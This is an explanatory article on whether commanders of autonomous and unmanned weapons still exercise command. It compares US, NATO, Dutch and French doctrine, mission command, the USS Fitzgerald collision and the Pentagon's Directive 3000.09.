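# Command responsibility for unmanned weapons: whether "command" requires a human to make every decision

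## Command, control and unmanned weapons: the terms

In military usage, command is a person's lawful authority over armed forces and the responsibility that comes with it. A commander exercises it mostly through other people. In what many armies call mission command, the commander sets an aim and some limits, and subordinates decide how to act within them. Unmanned weapons, meaning weapon platforms with no person aboard, complicate this arrangement because some of them can select and attack a target that no person has chosen. Governments, lawyers and officers disagree over whether someone who sends out such a weapon still commands what it does, partly because people use some of the terms in two or three senses.

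### A loitering munition and a broken link

A loitering munition is an armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives on it and destroys itself. Suppose a brigade commander orders one to search a valley for an hour and strike any tank of a particular model. After twenty minutes, enemy jamming cuts the radio link. Fifteen minutes later, the munition's sensors match a vehicle to the model, and it dives.

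The commander chose to use force, chose the weapon, set the area and time, named the type of target and, ideally, checked who else was likely to be in the valley. But the commander did not decide to hit this particular tank at this minute, with whatever was next to it, and could not react to anything that changed after the link failed. Laurent Gisel, head of the arms unit at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives examples of what can change or go unseen in AFP's *Robots tueurs* (2026). A soldier may surrender or be wounded between activation and firing, and the law then protects him. A munition that searches for enemy radars may find one on a site that civilians also use.

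Weapons of this kind exist, but it is less certain how often anyone has let them operate on their own. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* traces them back to the Israeli Harpy, which could find and destroy radar emitters by itself in the early 1990s. It also covers the Russian V2U, which reportedly selects and engages targets without an operator, though that account rests on intelligence from Ukraine, a party to the war. Some analysts concluded from a 2021 United Nations report that the Turkish Kargu-2 had attacked autonomously in Libya, but its manufacturer rejects that reading.

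### Command and control

Control is the means by which a commander directs forces, checks what they do and corrects it. It includes radios, reports, video feeds and the abort button. In the valley, the jamming destroyed most of the commander's control but did not affect command. After the link failed, the commander had the same responsibility as before and the same authority over the brigade and its weapons.

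Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, relies heavily on this difference in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), which argues that command secures responsibility for how forces use a technology "without necessarily requiring constant direct control". That is hard to dispute as a description of military life, since no general directs every rifle. But it leaves open how little control a commander can have before the authority becomes nominal. Control comes in degrees, unlike command, which a person either holds or does not. Some control is also exercised before launch. The boundary of the valley and the one-hour limit are controls, and they continue to work if the radio fails, provided the munition respects them. National definitions differ in how closely they link command and control.

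### Accountability and command responsibility

Two rules about responsibility have confusingly similar names. The accountability of the commander is a military rule that makes commanders answer for what their units do, whether or not they decided it. If a ship runs aground while the captain is asleep, the captain still answers for it and may lose command without having committed a crime.

Command responsibility is a doctrine of international criminal law that makes a superior liable for subordinates' crimes that the superior failed to prevent or punish. It therefore applies only when someone other than the superior has committed a crime. A commander who orders an unlawful attack is liable for the order itself, regardless of this doctrine.

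If the munition had mistaken a tracked excavator for a tank and killed its driver, the brigade commander would immediately have to answer for that to his or her superiors. Criminal liability for the order would depend on what the commander knew and intended when giving it. Command responsibility would apply only if a subordinate had committed a crime, and whether a munition could ever count as a subordinate is much disputed.

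Writers on autonomous weapons often conflate these terms. Devitt says that by responsibility she means command responsibility, but she then defines it by the conditions for moral blame (knowledge, capability, foresight) and a legal link between operator and machine. This is much broader than failing to prevent or punish. Just Security asks whether "command responsibility" could attach to a commander who approved a target package that a drone swarm then carried out unlawfully. That commander ordered the attack, so the more relevant question is what responsibility he or she bears for the order.

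The confusion matters because accountability is easy to assign. An army can declare by regulation that commanders answer for everything their autonomous weapons do, but the declaration would not show that a court could convict anyone or that the commander had decided anything.

### Two ways to be absent

People also say that autonomous weapons "remove the commander from the action". This can mean that the commander is absent from the scene, because he or she is far away, asleep or cut off by a broken link, or that the commander is absent from the decision to strike. Either can be true without the other.

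| Case | Is the commander at the scene? | Does the commander decide on this strike? | Does any person decide on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A commander approves a drone strike from another continent | No | Yes | Yes |
| A commander sleeps while a duty officer orders a strike under standing orders | No | No | Yes |
| A captain stands on the bridge while the ship's missile defences fire in automatic mode | Yes | No | No, though the crew can intervene |
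| The loitering munition dives after the jamming | No | No | No |

Armies have always operated while their commanders slept. The duty officer's judgement then takes the place of the commander's, and the officer can refuse, ask a question or wake somebody up. The argument is about the last column.

A broken link can cause either kind of absence, depending on what the weapon does next. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could lose contact and keep pursuing a target that an operator had already selected. In that case, losing the link removes only the operator's chance to call off the strike. In the valley, nobody had chosen a target when the link went down.

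### Unmanned, remotely operated, autonomous

An unmanned weapon may be remotely operated or autonomous, and some can work either way. A remotely operated platform has an operator who actively controls it from elsewhere. Autonomy depends on who or what selects and engages the target, not on whether anyone is on board. Phalanx, for example, is mounted on crewed warships. *Future Unmanned System Technologies* (Haider and Catarrasi, 2016) describes it as a radar-guided gun that fires at incoming missiles within seconds of detecting them, once its crew has switched on its automatic mode.

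The most widely quoted definition comes from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the US armed forces. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets ..." The 2012 version used "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the removal of "human", but the new text defines an operator as a person, so the deletion changes little. The Congressional Research Service (2026) observes that such categories depend on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets much more than on technical sophistication, so even a crude weapon can be autonomous.

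The directive separates autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which are meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a particular model of tank does not. The commander in the valley named a model, so the munition was working autonomously from launch, before any jamming. If the commander had instead selected one column of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft had just seen, the same munition with the same software could have counted as semi-autonomous.

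That boundary is less clear than it seems. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear under the directive whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one, and once it starts to do so, it is hard to say that a person selected the targets.

With some exceptions, mainly for supervised defensive systems, a weapon classified as autonomous needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this requirement in urgent cases. The weapon must also complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator, though a munition without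 a working radio can only end the engagement.

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that the weapon would not select new targets on its own if communications failed. The 2023 version omits this requirement. The omission probably matters less than it appears to, because a weapon designed to choose its own targets when the link drops would no longer fit the definition of semi-autonomous. The old rule also would not have covered the valley case, where the weapon was autonomous from the start.

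The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2021) defines these weapons by what triggers them. After activation, they select and apply force to targets without human intervention when something in their surroundings matches a "target profile", a "generalized approximation of a type of target". The user therefore does not choose the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. The commander in the valley is in almost exactly this position, and both definitions class that munition as autonomous.

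Gisel calls the anti-personnel mine an old form of autonomous weapon, since whoever lays it cannot know who will step on it, but the US directive expressly leaves mines out of its scope. Without an internationally agreed definition, factual claims are hard to compare. Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed offensive, fully autonomous weapons. AFP's *'A moral red line'*, published before the UN talks of November 2026, mentions analysts who had noted the use of autonomous weapons in US attacks on Iran. The two accounts may conflict, or they may refer to different kinds of weapons.

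The American wording may also change. President Trump ordered an updated directive in June 2026, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), and the Pentagon had 90 days to produce it. In November AFP still gave the US standard as "appropriate levels of human judgement", as in the 2023 text.

### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the person's role in the weapon's engagements. A person is in the loop if they approve each engagement, on the loop if they supervise and can stop the weapon, and out of the loop if they can do neither once the weapon is active. If somebody was watching the feed, the brigade commander's operator was on the loop for twenty minutes and out of the loop after that.

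The loop terms fit the US categories only roughly. "In the loop" is close to "semi-autonomous", but an operator who selects a whole formation has not approved each engagement within it. The Congressional Research Service equates the US definition of an autonomous weapon with "human out of the loop", but the directive also counts operator-supervised systems as autonomous, and their operators are "on the loop". The operator's position can also vary with how a force chooses to use a weapon. The American company Anduril marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop", while its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target, which would put the operator in the loop.

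Official statements use "human in the loop" loosely. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that US policy does not require a human in the loop, although Pentagon officials often say it does. A year later, an official quoted in Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The same article covers an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine, which anticipates a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That passage is in a chapter about the future and does not authorise any weapon, but it uses "in the loop" for a human who initiates actions, while elsewhere the phrase means a human who approves them.

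Some governments and officers prefer to define the loop more widely, as the whole process of choosing targets, weapons and limits before activation. The brigade commander was in the loop by that definition, but by the narrow one nobody was in it when the munition dived. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the valley and still disagree about whether a human was in the loop.

### Engagements and attacks

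An engagement is a single use of force by a weapon against one target, such as one dive on one tank. An attack is the unit to which the law of armed conflict applies its main duties. Those who plan or decide on an attack must direct it only at military targets (distinction). They must refrain if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage (proportionality). They must also take feasible steps to spare civilians (precaution).

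One attack may contain several engagements. Twelve munitions striking twelve tanks in a formation on one order can be a single attack, and a commander who weighed the three duties before giving the order may have met the law's requirements. A rule that a human must decide on each attack is therefore less strict than a rule that a human must approve each engagement, though supporters of the first rule often sound as if they want the second.

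How much less depends on how much can count as a single attack. An hour's search of one valley might count as one, but a week's search of a province is much harder to defend as one because the commander's judgement about civilians would be out of date long before the last strike. The ICRC observed in 2021 that forces mostly used autonomous weapons for limited periods, against certain military objects, in restricted areas without civilians and under close supervision. It also observed military interest in relaxing all of these limits.

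### The question

The question is whether the commander who sent the weapon still exercises command over an engagement that no person decides on at the time it happens, and what the commander must have decided, known and been able to do for that to be true.

There are four main answers. Some hold that a commander may decide in advance, so that a weapon that stays within the commander's limits is only carrying out a decision already made. Devitt's "advance control directive", modelled on the instructions patients leave for their future medical care, is one such proposal. In French thinking, a weapon may have some autonomy, but the commander must keep the assessment of the situation, i.e. the reasoning that weighs all the relevant factors before acting. Many supporters of meaningful human control, a disputed standard, want a human to decide on each attack. The fourth answer is an objection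 to how the question is framed. On this view, command is a relation between people, and since a weapon can neither understand an order nor answer for disobeying one, a commander can use it but cannot command it.

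## How US, NATO, Dutch and French doctrine define command

Each of those four answers depends on what command means, and armed forces define it in their doctrine. The Netherlands Defence Staff's *Netherlands Defence Doctrine* (2019) adopts NATO's description of doctrine as principles that are authoritative but require judgement to apply. Doctrine is therefore looser than law, and leaving a subject out of it neither permits nor forbids anything.

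In US, NATO, Dutch and French doctrine, command belongs to a person, who may leave most decisions to others but still answers for the result. The texts describe those who make the delegated decisions in terms that fit people, and the definitions of command do not mention machines.

### The United States

The US Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) defines command as the authority that a commander "lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment". The 2017 version of *Joint Publication 1*, then the leading text of US joint doctrine, included in command the authority and responsibility for using resources and for planning, organising, directing and controlling forces. It also included responsibility for the health, welfare, morale and discipline of personnel, which a commander can have only towards people.

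The dictionary's wording is slightly circular because it defines command in terms of a commander. Swain and Pierce (2017), in *The Officer at Work*, quote an older American definition that gave the authority to "an individual in the military service". Under the same text, the commander had to be "the controlling head" and the source of the energy that animates everyone else.

US Army Regulation 600-20 (2020) reserves command for eligible members of the armed forces who hold a military rank and a suitable office. No civilian except the president can command, although a civilian may supervise an installation. Chaplains have rank but cannot command. Command is therefore a legal status that many capable people lack, and a machine could not acquire it just by making good decisions.

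NIST's *Command and Control*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, reproduces the American definition from an earlier Defense Department dictionary. It defines command and control as "the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander" over assigned forces to carry out a mission. The commander does this through an arrangement of "personnel, equipment, communications, facilities, and procedures".

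A commander uses equipment, among other things, to direct forces. A radio is plainly equipment and an infantry company is plainly part of the forces, but an unmanned weapon that searches for its own targets could be either. If it is part of the forces, the commander directs it rather than using it like a radio, and it begins to look like a subordinate. The definition does not specify which it is, probably because there was no reason to address the question when the definition was written.

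### NATO

NATO's *AAP-06* (2017), the alliance's English and French glossary, defines command as the authority "vested in an individual of the armed forces" to direct, coordinate and control military forces. This is more explicit than the American dictionary about who holds command, because it requires an individual member of the armed forces. It is less explicit about whom that person commands, using "military forces" where the American definition uses "subordinates". NATO (2021) has since reissued the glossary, which standardises terms but does not itself set policy or doctrine.

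In allied usage, control has a narrower meaning than the one given earlier, which covered every means of directing and correcting a force. The 2017 edition of NATO's *AJP-01*, the alliance's highest doctrine publication, treated control as authority that a commander exercises over part of the activities of subordinate organisations, or of organisations not normally under his or her command. It carries responsibility for implementing orders and lets the commander verify what forces have done and compare the effect with what he or she intended. A commander who cannot find out what a weapon did has lost some control in this sense, but the glossary's definition of command does not require the ability to verify what forces have done.

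NATO has had more trouble defining "command and control" as a single term. *Mapping of C2* (2020), from the alliance's command and control centre (NATO C2COE), found only one agreed definition. That definition, from 2017, covers "the authority, responsibilities and activities of military commanders" in directing and coordinating forces and implementing orders. It appeared in a glossary of communication and information systems, but NATO had not included it in its doctrine. The centre called the gap remarkable, since one purpose of doctrine is to give allies a common language.

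The glossary's definition of command mentions only authority, while the agreed definition of command and control adds responsibilities. The 2010 edition of AJP-01, the allied joint doctrine, treated the commander's responsibility for accomplishing the mission as total, even where subordinates had received the authority to act. An officer who relied only on the glossary's definition of command could miss this responsibility and conclude that command is simply a right to give orders.

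### The Netherlands

Under its "NATO unless…" rule, the Dutch Defence Staff follows allied doctrine as closely as possible unless doing so would harm military effectiveness. It reserves national texts for points of Dutch emphasis. NATO's definition of command is therefore the default for Dutch forces.

The main Dutch text on the subject is the Ministry of Defence's *Joint Doctrine Publicatie 5 Commandovoering* (2012). *Commandovoering* means roughly "the conduct of command", but the Dutch forces translate the title as "Command and control", so one Dutch word covers what English-speaking officers divide into two terms. It is therefore harder to say in Dutch than in English that the commander in the valley kept command and lost control, because *commandovoering* includes both the authority to direct the force and the activity of directing it.

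The 2019 doctrine describes this activity as leading and managing a military organisation to achieve its objectives, and divides it into leadership, decision making and control. It also describes in some detail how a commander decides. He considers the contributions of subordinate commanders, the recommendations of his staff and, where time allows, the views of the level above. His own knowledge, experience and intuition then play an important part. This commander is human, but the Defence Staff wrote the description to explain good planning, and nothing in it suggests that intuition is a condition of lawful command.

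The Dutch Ministry of Defence has since replaced that text with the *Netherlands Defence Doctrine* (2025), which reflects new NATO agreements and gives more weight to defending the Netherlands and its allies against major threats. The Ministry presents it as a guide for thinking about military action and says it leaves room for military personnel to use their professional judgement.

### France

Under the French *Code de la défense* (Defence Code), a member of the armed forces who acts as a *chef* (a superior or commander) takes decisions and expresses them as orders. The *chef* takes on full responsibility for those orders and their execution, and has the right and the duty to demand obedience.

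The code also makes members of the armed forces responsible for carrying out the missions they receive. This responsibility does not release their superiors from any of their own ("ne dégage leurs supérieurs d'aucune de leurs responsabilités"). Responsibility can therefore grow as an order passes down the chain, because both the superior and the subordinate are answerable.

French officers serving in NATO also use its bilingual glossary, where the French term for command is *commandement*. But that wording is the alliance's, so the code is a better guide to the national position. It addresses *le militaire*, a serving person with a legal status, duties and a superior. The defence ministry's ethics committee later led a French debate about autonomous weapons that started from this idea of the responsible *chef*.

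### Where the texts agree

| Point | United States | NATO | Netherlands | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the holder of command be a person? | Yes. The Army limits command to eligible service members. | Yes: "an individual of the armed forces". | Yes, through NATO's definition. The 2019 doctrine also describes a human commander. | Yes. The Defence Code addresses the service member who acts as *chef*. |
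| What does the authority cover? | Subordinates, the use of resources, planning and direction, and the welfare and discipline of personnel. | Direction, coordination and control of military forces. | Leading and managing a military organisation to achieve its objectives. | Decisions, orders and the obedience of subordinates. |
| What may a commander delegate? | Authority to accomplish missions. | Authority to act within the commander's intent. | Authority over execution, to the lowest appropriate level. | The execution of missions. |
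| Can a commander delegate responsibility? | No. | No. Responsibility for the mission remains total. | The 2019 doctrine delegates authority and makes the commander accountable for the legitimacy of operations. | No. The superior keeps all of his or hers. |
| Must the commander make each decision? | No. | No. | No. Lower levels receive "full freedom of action" over execution. | No. |

The American texts state the rule in the fourth row most clearly. Under *Joint Publication 1*, commanders could delegate authority to accomplish missions but could not absolve themselves of responsibility for them. The Army's regulation makes commanders responsible for everything their command does or fails to do. That includes a private's mistake, even if no commander decided on it or could have foreseen it in detail.

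The commander's accountability applies regardless of who or what made the decision, so it readily extends to a unit's unmanned weapons.

The Dutch entry is the least firm in that row. The 2019 doctrine ties the commander's accountability to legitimacy, which includes compliance with humanitarian law and the rules of engagement. A commander may sacrifice surprise for security, or economy for flexibility, but legal legitimacy is the one principle that may never be traded for another.

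### How mission command works

Van Leussen (2019), in *Opdrachtgerichte commandovoering*, traces mission command to Prussia's defeat by Napoleon at Jena and Auerstedt in 1806. A commission under General Gerhard von Scharnhorst found that the Prussians had fought bravely but not cleverly. Their discipline was so rigid that nobody moved without an order, so they missed opportunities that French commanders, who had some freedom, could take. The commission also concluded that chaos is part of war and that no planning can remove it.

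Helmuth von Moltke, who later led the Prussian army, turned this into a method. His armies were growing and spreading over larger battlefields, and he could not direct everything even with the railway and the telegraph. He therefore gave short orders that stated what he wanted and why, and left his corps commanders to decide how. The method helped to beat the Austrians at Königgrätz in 1866, although some subordinate commanders made serious mistakes. Moltke kept giving subordinates this freedom, but concluded that every level had to understand the higher commander's intention so that initiative would serve the operation.

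Suppose a brigade commander needs to get his force across a river before dawn and sends a company ahead. Under mission command the order would work like this:

1. The commander states the intent: the brigade must be across by dawn, because the enemy will have reinforced the far bank by then. The company's task is to secure the bridge for it.
2. The commander sets limits and provides means. The company may not use artillery near the village and may not go beyond the ridge. It receives engineers and a mortar section.
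3. The company commander decides how to act, and explains the plan if there is time, so that the two can discover any misunderstanding.
4. The company finds the bridge destroyed. Its commander knows what the bridge was for, so he looks for another crossing, finds a ford upstream and secures that.
5. He reports what he has done. The brigade commander can accept the change, correct it or send more help.

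Nobody ordered the company to take the ford, and the company could have obeyed its order literally by holding the ruins of the bridge. The company commander could depart from the task because he knew its purpose. Shelling the village to clear the way to the ford would have served the same purpose but broken a limit.

Armies describe mission command differently, but Van Leussen's comparison of four doctrines found that all of them call for a clear intent, freedom of action and trust. The Dutch joint publication of 2012 gives subordinates a duty to pursue the superior's intent, and requires timely decisions and a commander determined to see the plan through. British doctrine refers to an "absolute responsibility" to act towards that intent. German doctrine adds that the superior must provide enough suitable means. In the US Army's 2012 version, subordinates exercise disciplined initiative and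 accept prudent risk. The Army's current manual, *ADP 6-0* (2019), adds competence to its list of principles and puts it first. French army texts call their version *commandement par intention*, or command by intent.

All of this assumes a capable and trusted subordinate. From 1888, German doctrine taught officers to ask what their commander would order in their position and with the same information. This requires an officer to imagine the commander's judgement in circumstances the commander never considered. By 1933, German leaders were expected to think at least two levels above their own. Van Leussen says that taking the initiative at the right moment requires knowledge and experience, and he calls trust the most important element. Trust develops through professional training, shared doctrine and time spent working together.

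Van Leussen's account of an Israeli failure shows how much mission command depends on subordinates understanding their orders. The Israeli armed forces had long used mission command successfully, but in the 2000s they adopted a more elaborate method of designing operations. In southern Lebanon in 2006, lower levels received orders so complex that they often did not understand their own role. In his view, this contributed heavily to the operation's failure. Their superiors still had lawful authority over them, but the subordinates could not use their freedom to serve a purpose they did not understand.

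Van Leussen argues that Western armies gave subordinates less freedom after the Cold War, even as they wrote mission command more firmly into their manuals. Modern communications made it easy to supervise the small forces that governments sent on peace operations, and political sensitivity moved decisions about the use of weapons to the highest level. Commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan usually had time to plan in great detail, and budget cuts reduced the training that trust depends on. Van Leussen wants armies to return to mission command, so he has a reason to stress its decline. But his examples show that commanders can keep the decision to use force for themselves, and that doctrine allows them to do so.

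Dutch submarine commanders had unusual room for initiative well before the doctrine changed, partly because nobody could reach them for long periods. Losing contact is therefore an old military problem, and navies handled it by putting a commander on the boat.

### When the commander is absent

The brigade commander in the example can go to sleep after giving the order and still hold command, because his staff and the company commander act with authority he has delegated. If he dies or is too badly wounded to function, somebody else has to take over, which armed forces call succession of command.

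Under the US Army's regulation, the senior eligible soldier regularly assigned to a unit takes command if its commander dies, becomes disabled or is absent, unless higher authority decides otherwise. Under similar rules in navies, a ship's second-in-command normally succeeds the captain. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's doctrine for maritime operations, *Grondslagen van het Maritieme Optreden* (2014), has a section on command authorities and the handover of command (*bevelsoverdracht*).

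Succession transfers both authority and responsibility, while delegation transfers only authority and leaves responsibility with the original commander. In both cases an identifiable person can give a lawful order, and succession rules exist to ensure that there is such a person even at the worst point in a battle. The rules would make little sense if a unit could carry on without a commander while its last orders remained valid.

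Succession rules do not apply when a captain is merely asleep. A watch officer then has the authority to act, and standing orders specify when to call the captain. This arrangement failed on an American destroyer in 2017, and the US Navy had to decide what a sleeping captain should be held accountable for.

### The USS Fitzgerald

At about 1:30 a.m. on 17 June 2017, the container ship *ACX Crystal* hit the starboard side of the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald* in busy waters off Japan's Izu Peninsula. Seven sailors died. Commander Bryce Benson, who had been the destroyer's captain for about five weeks, was asleep in his cabin. Lieutenant (junior grade) Sarah Coppock, the officer of the deck, was in charge of the ship on his behalf. The container ship's bow crushed Benson's cabin, and his crew had to pull him out of the wreckage.

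Coppock made the navigational decisions that night. *Fitzgerald* had a duty to give way, and the Navy's report of November 2017 found that Coppock had not manoeuvred as required, sounded the danger signal or tried to radio the other ship. She had not called the captain either, although Navy procedures required it. The report also found failures across the watch teams on the bridge and in the combat information centre, where sailors track nearby vessels.

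Benson made none of the decisions that led directly to the collision, and nobody gave him the chance to make one, but he was still accountable. US Navy Regulations make a captain's responsibility for the ship "absolute" unless competent authority relieves him of it. A captain may delegate authority over details, but remains responsible for the safety of the whole command. In August the Navy removed Benson from command and removed the ship's second-in-command and most senior enlisted sailor from their posts. Benson also received non-judicial punishment, which a superior can impose without a trial.

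Criminal law was a much less certain way to hold Benson accountable. In January 2018 the Navy announced charges against him and other officers that included negligent homicide, dereliction of duty and hazarding a vessel. It dropped the homicide charge against him later that year and the rest in April 2019, so no court decided whether he had committed a crime. The Secretary of the Navy instead issued a letter of public censure blaming him for failing to prepare his ship and crew. Coppock had pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty in May 2018.

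Few people in the dispute denied that a captain is responsible for his ship, and Benson himself accepted responsibility for *Fitzgerald*. His lawyers objected to a second round of punishment and argued that public statements by the Navy's most senior admirals had made a fair trial impossible. A military judge disqualified the admiral who oversaw the prosecutions. The censure was also open to criticism because the Navy publicly condemned Benson after it had given up trying to prove his guilt.

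Others asked why those aboard the ship had borne so much of the accountability. ProPublica's *Fight the Ship* (2019) described how senior leaders, despite warnings, had sent the destroyer to sea with a stretched crew, incomplete training and faulty equipment. The US Government Accountability Office had told Congress in September 2017 that 37 per cent of warfare certifications for the crews of cruisers and destroyers based in Japan had expired. Benson could not have fixed these problems in his five weeks in command. The Navy also removed the commander of the Seventh Fleet, but only after a second destroyer, the USS *John S. McCain*, collided with a tanker in August.

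The National Transportation Safety Board's 2020 report named the bridge team's failure to act as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors, including poor communication on board, the captain's insufficient planning for the hazards of the route, and the Navy's oversight of schedules, training and fatigue. The criticism of Benson's planning concerns what he did while awake, when he approved a route through heavy traffic and decided who would stand watch and when he would leave the bridge.

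The captain was therefore accountable both for his own earlier decisions and, simply because he was captain, for Coppock's. The second ground would have applied even if his planning had been perfect. The case of the sleeping captain does show that, under the doctrine, a commander need not make every decision, but people who cite it tend to leave out the officer of the deck, who was awake, had a duty to call him and could plead guilty to failing in that duty.

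The collision also illustrates succession. Until it happened, Benson was absent but still in command, and Coppock acted on delegated authority. Afterwards, Benson was evacuated because of his injuries, and the second-in-command took over the ship.

### Command as human will

Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, two Canadian defence researchers, thought that definitions like NATO's missed what commanders do. In *Re-conceptualizing Command and Control* (2002), they proposed defining command as "the creative expression of human will necessary to accomplish the mission". They defined control as the structures and processes that command devises to enable itself and to manage risk.

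The official definitions specify who has the authority, while Pigeau and McCann's specifies what the person with the authority must contribute. Under NATO's wording, an officer who holds a post and mechanically follows procedure is in command. Under Pigeau and McCann's definition, that officer has authority but is hardly commanding, while a corporal who finds a way out of an ambush is commanding, even without an appointment.

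They also break down the ability to command into competency, authority and responsibility. Competency includes physical, intellectual, emotional and interpersonal skills. The organisation grants part of a person's authority, and the person earns the rest from others. Responsibility includes both the formal duty to answer to superiors and the person's own willingness to accept an obligation. They want the three to be in balance. An officer with great authority who feels little responsibility is dangerous, and one with heavy responsibility but little authority cannot do the job. Benson's defenders could have emphasised that second imbalance, since he answered for a state of readiness that he had little power to change.

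The definition excludes machines only by including the word "human". It gives no reason why will or creativity must be human. Their account of responsibility offers a better argument. A person can accept an obligation and feel bound by it, and that acceptance gives others a reason to trust them. Mission command depends on this kind of trust. Whether something similar could be true of a machine is a separate question.

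Their definition also doesn't require a human to make every decision. They class rules of engagement, standard procedures, organisational structures and equipment as control. These all limit what a force can do, and people devise them in advance. Supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons can both cite this definition. A supporter could say that a munition's target list and search area are also control, and that the commander expressed his or her will in setting them. An opponent could reply that creativity is most necessary when the situation differs from what the commander foresaw, and that nobody exercises any in the last seconds before the munition dives.

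None of the American, NATO, Dutch or French definitions given above uses Pigeau and McCann's wording, though parts of their idea appear elsewhere in the texts. The US dictionary and NATO's glossary each have a second entry for "command", meaning an order, which they define as the commander's will expressed to bring about a particular action. This links command to will, but an order can be routine. The Dutch passages on intuition and the commander's determination come closer to Pigeau and McCann's idea, as does the old American text that Swain and Pierce quote, which describes a commander who animates the whole force. But these passages describe good commanders, and under the definitions themselves an unimaginative officer still holds command.

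### What the texts leave open

The wording alone strongly supports requiring a human commander. NATO requires an individual of the armed forces, French law refers to the service member, and the US Army restricts command to eligible people in uniform. Giving command to a machine would require changing these definitions and, in places, the law. But the drafters wrote "individual" to distinguish one officer from a committee or an institution, when humans were the only candidates for command, so the wording doesn't show that they considered machines and rejected them.

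The texts give much less support to a rule that the commander must make each decision. They encourage commanders to delegate decisions, and the Dutch doctrine places authority at the lowest level that can use it effectively. An objection to autonomous weapons based only on the commander not choosing each target would also apply to most of what armies have done since Moltke.

But under these doctrines, when a commander leaves a decision to someone else, that person is a subordinate with duties and a superior. The Dutch wording makes this fairly plain. Authority goes as far down the chain as is appropriate, and the stated purpose is the best possible "deployment of equipment and capabilities". People lower down receive the authority and use it to deploy equipment, and nothing in the sentence gives authority to the equipment.

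An argument that applies mission command to autonomous weapons therefore needs another premise. One is that the weapon can take the subordinate's place and exercise the freedom that doctrine gives a company commander. Another is that the weapon doesn't need to, because the commander has already made the decision and the weapon only carries it out. The definitions of command neither support nor rule out either premise. American weapons policy and NATO's targeting procedures, which deal with weapons directly, come closer to the second.

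## The view that a commander may decide in advance

On one view, if a commander has properly decided on a strike beforehand, nobody needs to decide on it at the moment it happens. The weapon then only carries out that decision. American weapons policy rests on this idea, two Dutch advisory councils defended it in 2015, and NATO's targeting procedures fit it fairly well.

The argument begins with ordinary military practice. Commanders set an aim, an area, a period and rules about what their forces may attack, and other people do the shooting without the commander approving every shot. The brigade commander in the valley set limits of the same kind. If the munition dives on a tank of the right model, inside the valley and within the hour, it does what the commander sent it to do, as a shell does when it lands where the gunners aimed.

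This view does not require the munition to understand its orders. The company commander at the river had to know what the bridge was for, because the bridge was gone and the order no longer matched the situation. Its defenders claim only that a commander can make an order narrow enough to need no interpretation, so they don't have to treat the weapon as a subordinate.

Some fairly old weapons support this view. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Need for Meaningful Human Control*, the AIV and CAVV (2015), which advise the Dutch government on international affairs and international law respectively, give the example of a German torpedo used in the Second World War. It ran for 400 metres, switched on microphones and steered towards the sound of a ship's propeller. Few people would deny that the captain who fired it had decided to attack, even if it turned towards a different ship in the same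 convoy.

### Hold, tight and free

Air defence crews may have only seconds to fire, so their commanders decide in advance what they are allowed to fire at. US joint doctrine on air and missile threats (Joint Publication 3-01) sets out three weapons control statuses, which NATO forces also use.

| Status | When a crew may fire | What happens to an aircraft that nobody can identify |
|---|---|---|
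| Weapons hold | Only in self-defence or on a formal order | The crew leaves it alone unless it attacks or an order comes |
| Weapons tight | At targets positively identified as hostile | The crew leaves it alone unless it attacks |
| Weapons free | At any target not positively identified as friendly | The crew may shoot it down |

A commander can set one status for helicopters and another for jets, or vary the status by area and hour. The rules of engagement apply in every case.

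Suppose friendly jets will return across a stretch of coast between two and three in the morning. The air defence commander orders weapons tight there for that hour. She orders weapons free further north, over a patch of sea that she has closed to friendly and civilian traffic. At 2.20 an aircraft that does not answer identification signals flies into the northern patch, and a battery shoots it down. The commander did not know about that aircraft, but she had already decided what would happen to any aircraft like it.

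She had also chosen which mistake to risk. Under weapons free, a friendly pilot who strays north with a broken transponder may die, while weapons tight may let through an enemy bomber that nobody can identify. Her order is reasonable because she closed the airspace first, but it would stop being reasonable if air traffic controllers then sent an airliner through it.

Armed forces therefore accept that a commander can decide about a whole category of targets. Under these statuses, though, the crew still looks at the radar track, applies the order and can hold fire if something seems odd. The American Patriot system can select and engage targets itself while its operators supervise. The AIV and CAVV concede that supervisors of such systems can shut them down after a mistaken engagement but may not have time to prevent one. When the system selects the targets, "positively identified as hostile"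 means whatever the software classifies as hostile, so a commander who orders weapons tight needs to know what that includes.

### The American directive

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 applies similar reasoning to autonomous weapons. Its main requirement is that designers enable commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The judgement concerns the use of force, so a commander may exercise it before launch and over several strikes at once.

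Miller's *Command Responsibility* (2021) contrasts this view with meaningful human control, a term that American delegates at the UN talks have criticised as ambiguous. In 2019 they argued that what mattered was whether machines helped carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. By that test, a weapon that nobody controls in flight can be acceptable if it reliably does what its commander intended.

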